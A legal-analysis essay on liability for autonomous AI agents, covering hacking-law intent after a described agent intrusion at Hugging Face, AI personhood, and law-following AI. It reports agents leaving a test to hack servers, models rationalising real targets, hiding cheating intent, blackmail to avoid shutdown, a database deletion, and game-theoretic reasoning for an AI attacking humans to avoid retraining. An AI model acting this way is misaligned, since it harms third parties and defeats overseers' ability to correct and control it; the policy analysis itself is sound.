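Fraud, hacking and battery generally require one of the first three, because the same act can be innocent. A salesman who gives a customer a false figure may believe it, and a bus passenger who hits a stranger may have lost his balance. Fraud therefore requires a lie, or at least indifference to the truth. Battery usually requires an intention to make contact, although some criminal laws also cover reckless injury.

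An article on Mondaq illustrates this with the example of a struggling hospital that has an AI agent bill the government, with instructions to maximise receipts without breaking the law. To keep the hospital open, the agent starts using billing codes that inflate the charges. Health care fraud requires someone to act "knowingly and willfully", and the staff were at worst negligent. The hospital probably escapes criminal liability too, because a company's criminal intent normally has to come from particular employees.

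### Applying the hacking law to the July intrusion

The main federal hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which creates crimes and lets some victims sue. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a plaintiff must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or in excess of it, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Almost any computer connected to the internet counts as protected.

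On 4 August 2026, a federal appeals court ruled in a dispute between Amazon and the AI company Perplexity, whose shopping assistant used customers' Amazon accounts at their request although Amazon had forbidden it. The court held that the customer was probably the one accessing Amazon's computers, because the Act covers people and the assistant was a tool. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the assistant couldn't work independently of its user and Perplexity's servers. The ruling concerned only a temporary order, and FindLaw reports that Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case.

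Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) comments that the hard part is working out which person did the accessing. That is easier in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI ran the AI agents itself and had no customer to blame. The appeals court also did not rule out a different result where an AI agent has more autonomy or the company's own servers contact the victim's.

Lack of authorisation is the easiest element to prove. Hugging Face hadn't invited the AI agents, and stolen credentials don't amount to permission.

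The Act defines damage narrowly, as harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems. Copying a private code repository probably doesn't count, but the basic offence requires only that the intruder obtained information, which these AI agents plainly did. In a lawsuit, the $5,000 of loss can include the cost of investigating and repairing an intrusion. Negligence law seldom covers those costs, so the Act would be very useful to Hugging Face if it applied.

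The case against OpenAI fails on intent. Its staff meant the AI agents to attack targets inside the test, but nobody at OpenAI wanted them in Hugging Face's servers or knew at the time that they were there. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, cites a Justice Department policy that requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who used to run the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he wouldn't consider a charge under the Act as it stands. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, also notes that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in.

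Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026), in *AI Gone Rogue*, are more optimistic about a prosecution. One provision of the Act punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and recklessly causes damage. They argue that running a hacking model with its safeguards off and a route to the internet could be reckless. But recklessness in that provision concerns only the damage, and the prosecutor must still prove intentional access. *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, a post on the software developer's blog Seldo, likewise notes that nobody can negligently hack someone. The Act also bars plaintiffs from using it to sue a developer for negligent software design.

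Cohen and colleagues also cite the Morris worm, a self-copying program that a graduate student, Robert Morris, released in 1988. It disabled computers across the early internet, and an appeals court upheld his conviction even though he hadn't meant to do damage. But Morris wrote the program to enter other people's computers, whereas OpenAI meant its AI agents to stay inside the test. Their other example, a 2021 case over a remote software update that damaged a car's systems, has the same weakness, since Porsche deliberately sent the update to the car. These cases would be more useful against a company that deliberately sent an AI agent into someone's computer, where it did unexpected harm.

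Another possibility is wilful blindness, which Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) discusses. Courts can treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it. OpenAI left its hacking evaluations unmonitored, but a prosecutor would need evidence that someone did this to avoid finding out. The decision to continue after the alert on 27 June looks more like recklessness or negligence, because staff looked at the warning and misjudged it.

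The Perplexity ruling could make the gap wider for ordinary customers. Suppose the man who wanted a place in a full fitness class had lived in California, and an AI agent running on his computer had hacked the booking system. A court might decide that he accessed the system, but he didn't intend to hack anything. The developer might have known that its agent sometimes did this, but wouldn't have accessed the system itself. Neither would be guilty, because the act and the knowledge would belong to different people.

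An article in Just Security argues that the unpredictability of generative AI may protect developers wherever the law requires knowing or wilful conduct. A developer may therefore be less likely to be liable under hacking law if it can't foresee what its AI agents will do, and even less likely if it doesn't observe them.

State law could produce a different answer. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that an advocacy group sued OpenAI over the intrusion on 29 September under California's computer-access law. The group seeks a court order against unauthorised access by OpenAI or its AI agents, but not damages. OpenAI calls the suit meritless. The California law also covers a person who causes access, which describes what OpenAI did more naturally, but the group must still meet the law's requirement of knowing conduct.

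### What a developer can be said to have known

Ryan Calo, co-director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, doubts that a criminal case would succeed. In the lab's *Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says* (2026), he says the company would have to be "at least reckless", which he explains as being "substantially certain the crime would occur" and going ahead anyway. Most lawyers would call that knowledge, so his test is harder to meet than "reckless" suggests.

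Paul Ohm, the Georgetown professor who testified to the Senate, suggested taking the published reports on the intrusion and replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". The result, he said, would read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". The substitution shows how serious the conduct was, but it also supplies the human intent that is missing from the real case. Ohm recognises this difficulty. LaCasse reports in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* that he suggested letting victims sue developers and deployers under the hacking law when an AI agent attacks them. Since victims can already sue over violations of that law, his amendment would help only if it removed the need for a human to have intended the access.

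Calo expects it to become easier to prove that a company could have anticipated an attack. By the time of the hearing, Senator Hawley could list recent attacks on the US Commerce and Education departments, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Australian government, according to the Chinese-language report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer interviewed by Johnson, thinks only the first company could say it didn't know its AI agents might do this. After several incidents, Kajunju considers another at least "knowing".

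That goes too far. Other developers can learn about a risk from a public incident, so one that ignores the same risk is more likely to be reckless than negligent. Knowledge, by contrast, requires practical certainty. Anthropic's first search found three intrusions in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. If it repeated all those runs without changing anything, and each independently carried that same risk, there would be about a 95% chance of at least one more intrusion. A manager who knew this would be nearly certain that some run would break into somebody's computer, even though any particular run almost certainly wouldn't.

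Lawyers have generally resisted treating this sort of statistical certainty as intent. A company building a large dam may be almost sure that a worker will die, yet the death is not a battery. The latest Restatement of tort law would limit intent based on near certainty to cases where the defendant is nearly certain of harming a particular person or a small group. A developer could fall outside that limit if it did not know whose server would be harmed next.

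What a developer learns from an earlier incident also depends on how closely it resembles the later one. Seldo points to a May 2026 paper, co-written by OpenAI staff, on the hacking test that OpenAI used in July. In the paper's experiments, GPT-5.5 succeeded 210 times, but 90 of those times it exploited a different weakness from the assigned one. This was a warning that models would take unapproved routes to a solution, but not that they would leave the test and attack another company. OpenAI's staff had a much clearer warning in late May, when they saw AI agents reaching the internet.

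Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record their reasons whenever they decide to reduce safeguards, because a documented risk analysis can help rebut a charge of recklessness, provided the company acted on it.

### Three repairs

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to hack, but the order created no new offence. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, reports that Republicans complained in December that the government wasn't enforcing existing laws. It isn't clear that any existing hacking law applies when nobody intended the hack.

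In their 2024 essay *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, which Mondaq quotes, Yale law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that rules based on intention might shield people who use AI from liability. Instead of looking for intent, they would hold AI agents, and the people and companies that use them, to objective standards such as reasonable care or strict liability. A court could also presume that someone intended the foreseeable consequences of an act, without asking what anyone was thinking.

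They argue that intent requirements often exist to protect human freedom. For example, people might stop discussing politicians if they had to pay for every honest mistake. Software has no such freedom to protect. This is a good reason not to give an AI agent a human's defences, but the people who could go to prison are human. Mondaq notes that American courts generally don't allow imprisonment without some personal blame. There are limited exceptions. For example, executives can be guilty of minor food and drug offences they knew nothing about. Objective standards therefore suit damages and corporate fines better than prison sentences.

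Another approach attributes the AI agent's apparent aims to the company. *The Phantom Agent*, a May 2026 paper by Daniel Gervais and John Nay, argues, as Seldo describes it, that courts have always inferred intent, and sometimes invented it, to decide who is responsible, rather than simply reporting what is in someone's head. They could do the same for an AI agent without deciding whether it has a mind. If an AI agent tries another route whenever one is blocked, and stops once it has the answers to a test, then for practical purposes its aim was to get those answers. Above the Law quotes OpenAI describing its models as "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test.

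The law could treat a model as having intent without making it a legal person, contrary to Seldo's objection. A statute could count the AI agent's apparent aim as the company's without giving the agent any rights or duties.

A more serious problem is that attribution could also let a company rely on its AI agent's mistakes. Anthropic's models, for example, explained away evidence that their targets were real. A human who honestly believed the targets were simulated would have a good defence to a hacking charge. If Anthropic could use the same defence, it would escape liability because of the fault it found in its models. Under an objective standard, a court would ask whether that evidence should have been enough to show that the targets were real.

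Senators Hawley and Murphy would instead amend the hacking law through their AI Agent Accountability Act, which they announced on 1 October, according to Targeted News Service. According to 葉, a developer would face civil and criminal liability if it knew or should have known that its AI agent could hack and failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking. An operator would be liable if it knew that its AI agent would recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. Roll Call describes Hawley's plan differently, reporting that AI companies would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment.

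The two accounts of the developer test would require different proof at trial. OpenAI knew its models could hack, because it was measuring how well they hacked. Under the version in 葉, the case would therefore depend on whether the company's precautions were reasonable, as in negligence. A test of reckless design would also require proof that someone at OpenAI was aware of the danger and disregarded it.

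Murphy said executives could go to prison, which would be a severe penalty if carelessness were enough to convict them. Bailey doubts that amending the Act would help, since laws like it are supposed to apply to every technology equally. But the Act requires human intent, and an AI agent can break into a system without anyone intending it, so leaving the Act unchanged also treats the technologies differently.

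### A written plan and a scattered one

Suppose a shop's AI agent writes in its recorded reasoning that it will take a supplier's password from an email and use it to change an invoice, and then does so. Nobody reads the record until the supplier complains. Under present hacking law, the record doesn't show that any human intended the access. If an employee had read it in time and let the agent continue, the case against the employee would be much stronger. A company worried only about prosecution might therefore prefer that nobody read such records.

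An objective standard changes this incentive. A court could find the company negligent for not using inexpensive software that could have flagged the plan. The company would then have good reason to monitor the AI agent's reasoning and actions quickly enough to intervene, because reasonable monitoring would be part of its defence.

If the law attributed the AI agent's aims to the company, the written plan would be close to a confession. The company would be liable whether or not anyone had read the plan, so it would want to find and stop such plans. But it could also reduce its liability by keeping fewer records or training the AI agent not to write down incriminating plans. OpenAI researchers found in 2025 that penalising a model for expressing an intention to cheat could teach it to hide the intention and keep cheating. Attribution would therefore work better with a duty to preserve reasoning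 records, which Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research recommended to the Senate, and a ban on training models to make those records look innocent. According to 葉, Hobbhahn also warned that within twelve months models might be using language humans can't understand. If that happened, courts would have to infer the AI agent's aims from its actions.

Under the Hawley-Murphy bill, a developer would have reason to test whether its AI agents can hack and to monitor whether its safeguards work. 葉 reports that operators would have less reason to watch their AI agents if their liability depended on knowledge. A shop, for example, would be safer in court if it never looked at its agent's record. A recklessness test would reduce this problem but not remove it.

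Suppose that no AI agent has the whole plan. One copy lists a supplier's web addresses, another tries a password that a third has found, and a fourth copies whatever files become available. A fifth deletes the activity records to save space. Each step has an innocent explanation, but together the agents have broken into the supplier's computers and hidden the evidence. Davis Wright Tremaine cites METR's count of about 700 AI agents that carried out the Hugging Face attack, so five participants would not be unusual.

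Attribution is difficult here because there may be no guilty aim to attribute. A court could combine what all the copies knew and did, which is more defensible for copies of one model working on the same task than for unrelated people. But it might mistake a series of accidents for a plan. Refusing to combine the copies' knowledge and actions would let a company reduce its liability by dividing work into pieces too small to look suspicious. Combining them would give the company a reason to monitor messages between copies and look for plans that only become visible across many tasks.

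Under an objective standard, a court could ask whether the company had taken reasonable care with the whole group of agents, for example by limiting their network connections and monitoring their combined effect on outside systems. It wouldn't have to search for a plan. The developer test reported by 葉 would work similarly for hacking, but the Hawley-Murphy bill wouldn't help if the scattered plan were a fraud without hacking.

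Each person in a company can also know only part of what happened. At OpenAI, the people who responded to the July outage didn't know what their colleagues had seen in May. In 1987 a federal appeals court allowed a jury to combine what different employees of a bank knew when deciding what the bank knew. In 2009 another appeals court doubted that an intent to defraud could be pieced together in the same way. Combining the OpenAI employees' knowledge would help prove that the company was aware of a serious risk, but it wouldn't show that anyone intended to break into Hugging Face.

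## Legal personhood for AI systems

Even if nobody at OpenAI intended the break-in at Hugging Face, a prosecutor can't charge the AI agents that carried it out, and Hugging Face can't sue them, because they aren't legal persons. A small group of scholars would consider giving future AI systems that status. The most developed argument for doing so is that humans would be safer if a powerful AI system had something to lose.

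### A bundle of rights and duties

Legislators can grant some of the rights and duties that make up legal personhood without granting the others. A company can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued, but it can't vote or marry. A child can own a house and, through an adult, sue someone who damages it, but can back out of most contracts.

A plaintiff can sue a ship by name. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) explains that such a suit gives the court power over the ship, so the court can settle the claims of everyone with an interest in it, including owners nobody can find. The suit doesn't make the ship a legal person, just as *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828) didn't make the wine one. Legislators could extend this kind of suit to AI agents. A court could then seize an account or server that an unidentified AI agent was using,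 without giving the agent any rights.

Personhood is also different from moral status. An entity has moral status if how others treat it matters for the entity's own sake. A company is a legal person although it feels nothing. A dog can suffer, and animal welfare laws protect it, but it is legally an object. Legislators could therefore let an AI system own money without deciding whether it is conscious, or forbid cruelty to AI systems without letting them own anything.

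Being identifiable also doesn't make something a person. Police can use a number plate to find out who owns a car, and a register of AI agents would do a similar job. Alexander and colleagues use "legal identity" to mean something much stronger, a state's official recognition of a natural person, such as a human being. States create companies and can dissolve them, but they don't create natural persons and can't take away their basic rights.

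### Electronic persons and the liability shield

In *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992), the American law professor Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI system could serve as a trustee, managing property for someone else's benefit. One objection was that an AI trustee couldn't repay any money it lost. Solum thought insurance might solve that, but it was harder to say how anyone would punish an AI trustee for deliberate wrongdoing.

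In February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for repairing the damage they cause. The Parliament also asked it to consider compulsory insurance and a compensation fund. The Commission never proposed electronic persons, and in 2020 the Parliament itself said that AI systems have no legal personality.

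The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant set out the main objection to legal personhood for AI systems in *Of, For, and by the People* (2017). People could use an AI system with legal personhood to avoid liability, because the system would owe the damages and might have no money to pay them. The International Tin Council protected governments in this way. Several governments set it up to support the price of tin, and in 1985 it ran out of money, owing hundreds of millions of pounds. Britain's highest court decided that the council was a separate legal person and that its creditors couldn't make the member governments pay.

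Suppose a company earns €5 million a year from an AI agent that has a 2% yearly chance of doing €400 million of damage. The expected harm is €8 million a year, so a company that had to pay for it would switch the agent off. If the law instead makes only the agent liable, and the agent has €10 million in its account, the law has deliberately created a judgment-proof defendant, one that can't pay the full damages. The company then expects to lose only €200,000 a year and will keep the agent running.

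*From Slaves to Synths?* (2026) points out that ordinary companies raise the same difficulty, because company law already struggles with the risks people take when their liability is limited. But an ordinary company has people behind it, and Blycha and colleagues note that those who control it can suffer when it fails to meet its obligations. They consider the power to enforce meaningful consequences the most important feature of personhood, and it isn't obvious what those consequences would be for an AI system with nobody behind it.

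The objection that personhood would shield developers is decisive against a law that makes an AI system liable instead of its developer, but much weaker against one that makes both liable. Employees are legal persons, and their employers still pay for the harm they do at work. Personhood could help some victims, because vicarious liability requires someone other than the employer to have committed a legal wrong, which an AI agent can't currently do. Developers can also already shield themselves without AI personhood, by putting their riskiest tests in a subsidiary with very little money. The danger is political, because a company that has to fund its AI agent's account will probably ask for a cap on its own liability in return, as the nuclear industry did.

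*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes an ancient version of that bargain. A Roman slave was not a legal person but could run a business with a fund his master had set aside. The master owed the slave's trading partners no more than the fund contained, unless he had ordered the deal, in which case he owed the full debt. Applied to AI agents, this rule would cap OpenAI's liability for the July intrusion, because nobody ordered the intrusion.

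### State bans and the Pope's warning

Several American states have pre-emptively ruled out AI personhood, including Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. According to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), Oklahoma's House passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and bills were pending in Ohio, Tennessee, South Carolina, Washington and Missouri at the end of June. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio?* counts bills in twelve states since 2022 and lists Tennessee's among four that have passed.

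Idaho's law denies personhood to animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment as well as AI systems, and Utah's adds land, plants, atmospheric gases and the weather, according to *Legal Personhood of Potential People*. Meeker (2025) summarises Ohio's bill in *Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement* as declaring AI systems "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law and denying them any form of personhood. The bill's sponsor told News From The States that he wants courts to hold the human responsible, "not some machine that somebody hid behind".

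These bans don't make anyone liable for harm. A victim in Idaho still has to prove negligence, a defect or some other ground for liability. The bans also may not block the most practical form of AI personhood, a company that humans own and AI systems run, because the legal person is the company. The Regulatory Review goes too far in objecting that such laws close the question permanently, since a legislature can repeal its own statute, though it may be slow to do so.

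On 30 October 2026, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, as Catholic World News reported in *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development*. He wanted decisions about life, freedom and the use of force to stay under human oversight, and thought institutions to apply ethical principles were now needed more urgently than further principles.

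His concern is realistic, because companies such as Air Canada have tried to blame their software even though it isn't a legal person. But the tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument without needing a law on personhood, and California's ban on the autonomy defence addresses such blame-shifting more directly than Idaho's law does.

### A game in which both sides attack

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, want to give powerful AI systems rights because those systems may be dangerous. Their paper *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) begins with an AI system that has long-term goals, at least some of which its owner doesn't share. It can anticipate what people will do, and it is roughly as capable as humans, so it could win or lose a fight with them. Salib and Goldstein put GPT-4 in a weaker category because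 its owner could turn it off instantly.

The owner of a capable AI agent wants it to work only on the owner's goals. An AI whose goals overlap 40% with the owner's is worth much less than a replacement whose goals overlap 80%, so the owner has good reason to delete or retrain the first AI. The police and the courts would take the owner's side. Once deleted or retrained, the AI would achieve little of what it wants, so it has reason to act first and make sure that humans can't retaliate. Humans who expect this have the same reason to act first and make sure that the AI can't retaliate.

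Salib and Goldstein model this as a game with two moves. "Attack" means trying to disempower the other side permanently, which for humans includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. "Ignore" means leaving the other side alone. Salib and Goldstein invented the payoffs, and their argument depends on how the payoffs compare rather than on their exact size.

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
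| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, humans 1,000 | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | AI 3,000, humans 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. So whatever humans do, the AI does better by attacking, and the same is true of humans. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would get 3,000 each if they ignored each other.

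Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects humans to shut it down if they can, and a court can't do much worse than that.

A right not to be deleted might help, but not reliably. Humans could still make the AI work almost entirely for them, and Salib and Goldstein suppose that the AI would then get 1,500 if it obeyed and humans would get 3,500. The AI would do better by obeying than by fighting, which would give it 1,000. But if a successful surprise attack were worth 3,999 rather than 5,000, humans would have to give up more than 1,000 of the 3,999 to make obedience worthwhile for the AI. That would leave them with less than the 3,000 they could get by ignoring it, so no arrangement of this kind would be stable. The AI might also doubt that humans would keep respecting a right that costs them money.

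### How trade is supposed to bring peace

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for torts. Courts can enforce small bargains. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in exchange for some computing power to use as it likes, and then make another deal. A contract not to fight would be worthless, because a successful attack might leave no court to enforce it.

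Without contracts, each trade is a small prisoner's dilemma, since the buyer would rather keep the money and the seller the goods. Once a court can make a cheater pay, both sides do best by keeping the bargain, and each gains 3 per trade. A successful attack gains 5,000, but a side can attack only once, while it can trade repeatedly and will have gained 5,001 after 1,667 trades.

Peace is now the best outcome for both sides, but it isn't guaranteed. If the AI expects humans to attack, it still does better by attacking. Salib and Goldstein recognise this and argue that early, visible rights would reassure the AI. Their numbers can also show how much reassurance it needs. If the AI expects to gain *V* from peaceful trade, and believes there is a probability *q* that humans will trade rather than attack, then trading is the better choice if

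q × V > 5,000 × q + 1,000 × (1 − q),

which means that *q* must be greater than 1,000 ÷ (*V* − 4,000).

| Trades the AI expects | Gain from trade | Confidence in humans it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,667 | 5,001 | 99.9% |
| 2,000 | 6,000 | 50% |
| 4,000 | 12,000 | 12.5% |

If trade is only slightly more valuable than attack, the AI would have to be almost certain of human goodwill to choose trade. The argument is much more convincing if both sides expect a long and very profitable future together.

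That expectation is fragile. Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the lower value people put on later gains, and say that including it would generally just mean more trades are needed. This isn't right if trade might end at any time. Suppose each trade has a 0.1% chance of being the last, perhaps because a new government might cancel the AI's rights. The AI can then expect 1,000 trades on average, worth 3,000, so attacking looks better however long trade might continue. The chance has to be below 0.06% for peace to be the better choice. These figures are invented, like the others, but an AI that expects its rights to be temporary, or expects a newer model to replace it soon, has much less reason to keep the peace.

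### Would it work on a real AI system?

The argument for legal personhood works only if an AI system cares about what it could earn. Salib and Goldstein reasonably expect this of systems with long-term goals, since nearly any such goal takes money and computing power. But the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face needed only the answers to a test, so a promise of future income would probably not have influenced them. Today's AI agents can therefore do serious damage without having the long-term goals that the argument depends on.

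Courts also have to be able to enforce their orders against the AI. A judge can freeze an account at an American bank or order a cloud company to stop supplying computing power, but can't easily reach a copy of the AI running on stolen servers abroad. Salib and Goldstein wouldn't give AI systems every right that humans have, because some rights could upset the balance of power that keeps the peace. With a right to reproduce, AI systems could soon outnumber humans. A right to self-improvement could make them much more powerful very quickly, and a right to privacy could hide what they can do. Salib and Goldstein also suggest that an AI could lose its rights if it spent its money on weapons or political influence. It might have to keep records of how it used its computing power and give regulators copies of its weights. These conditions would provide much of the control, and regulators could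 impose many of them on the developer today.

*Against Coercion* (2026) would go much further and give an AI inalienable ownership of its own weights and the computing resources it needs to exist. It argues that the AI would remain loyal afterwards partly because the arrangement would protect AI systems from one another. But a developer that no longer owned the weights might need the AI's permission to correct a dangerous fault, and would then lose one of the few abilities that developers reliably have.

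Humans must also keep having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage, the principle that it can make sense to hire someone who is worse than you at a job. A tax lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of work, so she is better off paying an accountant $300. Similarly, an AI short of chips might pay humans to look after its servers rather than use chips to control robots. But if it were short of energy, humans would be using up what it most needed, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it would do better to let them starve.

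Even where humans and AIs would both do better by trading than by fighting, the terms might be poor for humans. In one of their examples, a war would destroy 20% of the world's resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer a peaceful split that gave each more than 40%. If the AI's chance of winning rises to 90%, it can expect 72% from fighting and humans only 8%. Peace is still possible, but humans can't hope to keep more than 28%.

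Salib and Goldstein also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among humans. In a randomised experiment, for example, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. Much of the wider research supports this. But Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 despite being major trading partners, and no human trading partner has been able to copy itself or become several times more capable within a few years.

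The strongest worry is that an AI could get rich peacefully and attack once it no longer needed people. Salib and Goldstein reply that without rights it would have attacked anyway, so rights could at worst delay the conflict, though they admit that the delay might make it more destructive. This reply holds only if the first matrix describes the situation correctly, and they acknowledge that other games could describe it instead. If an AI without rights would probably not have attacked, because its goals were harmless or its overseers were competent, giving it money and legal protection could create a danger.

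### Punishing something that can copy itself

A court that found an AI agent liable could fine it, suspend it or order its deletion. Each penalty works on a human partly because the human has one body and wants to stay out of prison.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man who accepts his AI assistant's offer to speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself and brings in AI agents from other companies. Three months later, FBI agents tell the man that his network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and none of the others admits to approving the connection. To punish the culprit, a court would first have to decide how many separate AIs could be responsible.

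Deleting one copy of an AI agent is a weak deterrent if the other copies share its goal. If a group of copies can gain $10,000 from an illegal act and a new copy costs $10, replacing the copies a court catches and deletes is a small expense. A fine on the group's shared account could work better, but if the chance of being caught is only 10%, the fine has to exceed $100,000 to outweigh the gain. An account containing $20,000 can't cover that, and the copies may move the money before the court can seize it.

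Like the threat of dismissal, a threat of deletion won't influence an AI agent that doesn't care about being deleted, and it may provoke one that wants to keep running. Arbel and colleagues mention experiments in which AI models attempted blackmail to avoid a shutdown. Retraining is usually a better option for the developer, since it changes every copy the developer runs. Direct penalties become useful only when retraining doesn't work reliably, which Arbel and colleagues think will often happen.

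One proposed solution is the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could own property, make contracts and be sued. Each official act would carry a digital certificate linking it to the company and so to its human owners. A fine would leave the AI managers with less computing power for their goals, so they would have reason to obey the law and to share control only with AI systems that had the same goals. A-corps that chose their managers badly would lose money and eventually close.

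This gives the court a stable target without requiring it to tell the copies apart. However, it suits business better than hacking. Arbel and colleagues say that without the certificate, the A-corp has legally done nothing. An AI system breaking into a server has no reason to use its certificate, so the law would need another rule for harm done without one. Otherwise, it would create the shield that Bryson, Diamantis and Grant warned about. Lynn LoPucki, a law professor, wants to ban businesses run by algorithms because he thinks they would mostly be useful for crime, and he fears they would move to the countries with the weakest rules. Arbel and colleagues answer that governments could deny businesses that moved there access to American customers and computing power.

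### Personhood and the off switch

Several prominent people, including the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and the historian Yuval Noah Harari, oppose rights for AI systems because those rights might stop humans from switching off a dangerous one. Alexander and Simon (2026) reply in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that this risk depends on the kind of personhood. If an AI system had rights only through a company, the state could dissolve the company.

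The conflict is serious only if the law recognises an AI system as a natural person, and Alexander and Simon don't think it should recognise any current system as one. They argue that even for a system with that status, American law would allow a reversible suspension that saved its weights and current state. Such a suspension would be legally comparable to quarantine or pretrial detention, not execution. Permanent deletion would be much harder to justify.

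The distinction is sensible, but even a reversible suspension can do harm. An AI that humans suspend and never restart has lost as much as one they delete, and it might resist for the same reason. Timing matters even more to control. The AI agent at PocketOS deleted a database in nine seconds, so a hearing before suspension would be useless. The law would have to let people stop the system first and justify themselves later, much as the AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to obey a shutdown order while they contest it.

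Alexander and Simon also suggest that an AI with rights might cooperate more readily with a shutdown. That is possible, but nobody has shown it, and a developer would be unwise to rely on that cooperation instead of an off switch that works without it.

### Natural persons, or evidence about humans

In earlier work with Pinard, Alexander and Simon took a more radical view of the distant future, tentatively preferring to recognise a few very advanced AI systems as natural persons. They thought that treating AI systems as objects was adequate for those of 2025, but could make the law incoherent once robots closely resembled people and humans wanted to marry them or leave them money. Company-style personhood would solve some of these problems but create others.

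Their reason is legal consistency, not the welfare of AI systems. But this consistency would make AI systems harder to control. Legislators could withdraw an A-corp's rights if the experiment went badly, while a natural person's basic rights are supposed to be permanent. It would be rash to give permanent rights to a system whose developers couldn't yet predict its behaviour.

Mukherjee and Chang take the opposite approach and would give AI systems no rights or duties. They would have courts examine how an AI agent works and use the results as evidence about the people who built and used it. Courts would treat the agent's pursuit of a goal as a proxy for intent, its ability to predict consequences as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for reasonable care. They would then use a diagram of who and what influenced each step to help divide responsibility among the developer,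 any company that adapted the model, the deployer and the user.

In one example, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates several other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. Nobody can sue the AI agents, and the user asked for nothing illegal. Under this approach, a court would consider whether the developer built a system that gathers information without checking whether it is allowed to take it.

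OpenAI wasn't monitoring what the AI agents wrote during the July intrusion. This would be strong evidence about how much care the company took. It also means the agents' ability to predict consequences would be much weaker evidence of what the company foresaw.

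## Legal duties built into the AI agent

Legislators could also give AI agents legal duties without giving them rights. *Law-Following AI*, by Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan (the Yale professor who defends negligence), Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, proposes that AI agents should have to obey the most important laws, and that developers should have to build them to do so. It presents these built-in duties as an addition to liability law.

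The paper calls an entity with duties a "legal actor". A court could attribute acts to it and decide whether they were illegal, but it needn't be able to own anything or sue anyone. Duties and rights don't have to go together, since young children have rights and few duties. The historical example of people with duties and no rights is slavery, which the paper mentions for completeness and rejects as a model. It also accepts that people may eventually want to give rights to AI agents that become important to the economy.

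The argument for giving AI agents legal duties is that they can read a law and change what they do to comply. Nobody blames a knife for a stabbing, but if a knife could tell that its owner was about to commit murder and could retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so.

### AI henchmen

A law-following AI agent pursues its user's aims within the law. An "AI henchman" is just as loyal but breaks the law whenever doing so benefits the user on balance.

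A competent AI henchman, an agent willing to break the law for its user, often behaves well to avoid attracting attention. If users have to pay for their agents' frauds, a henchman has a reason to avoid frauds that a victim could trace, but not frauds that nobody will discover. Stricter liability might therefore lead henchmen to hide their frauds better as well as behave better.

Unlike a human accomplice, an AI henchman can't be offered a lighter sentence in exchange for testimony, and its owner may be able to erase its memory. It might also hide its crimes from its owner, who could then truthfully deny knowing about them and might escape conviction under any law that requires knowledge. The paper predicts some demand for henchmen, because every legal limit on an AI agent makes it less useful to customers who are willing to break the law.

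In *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025) worry most about governments' use of AI agents. In one of their scenarios, set in 2032, a president who is losing an election orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent. The agents hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. A human soldier would have a duty to disobey that order. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan want officials to verify that AI agents will refuse illegal orders before trusting them with government power.

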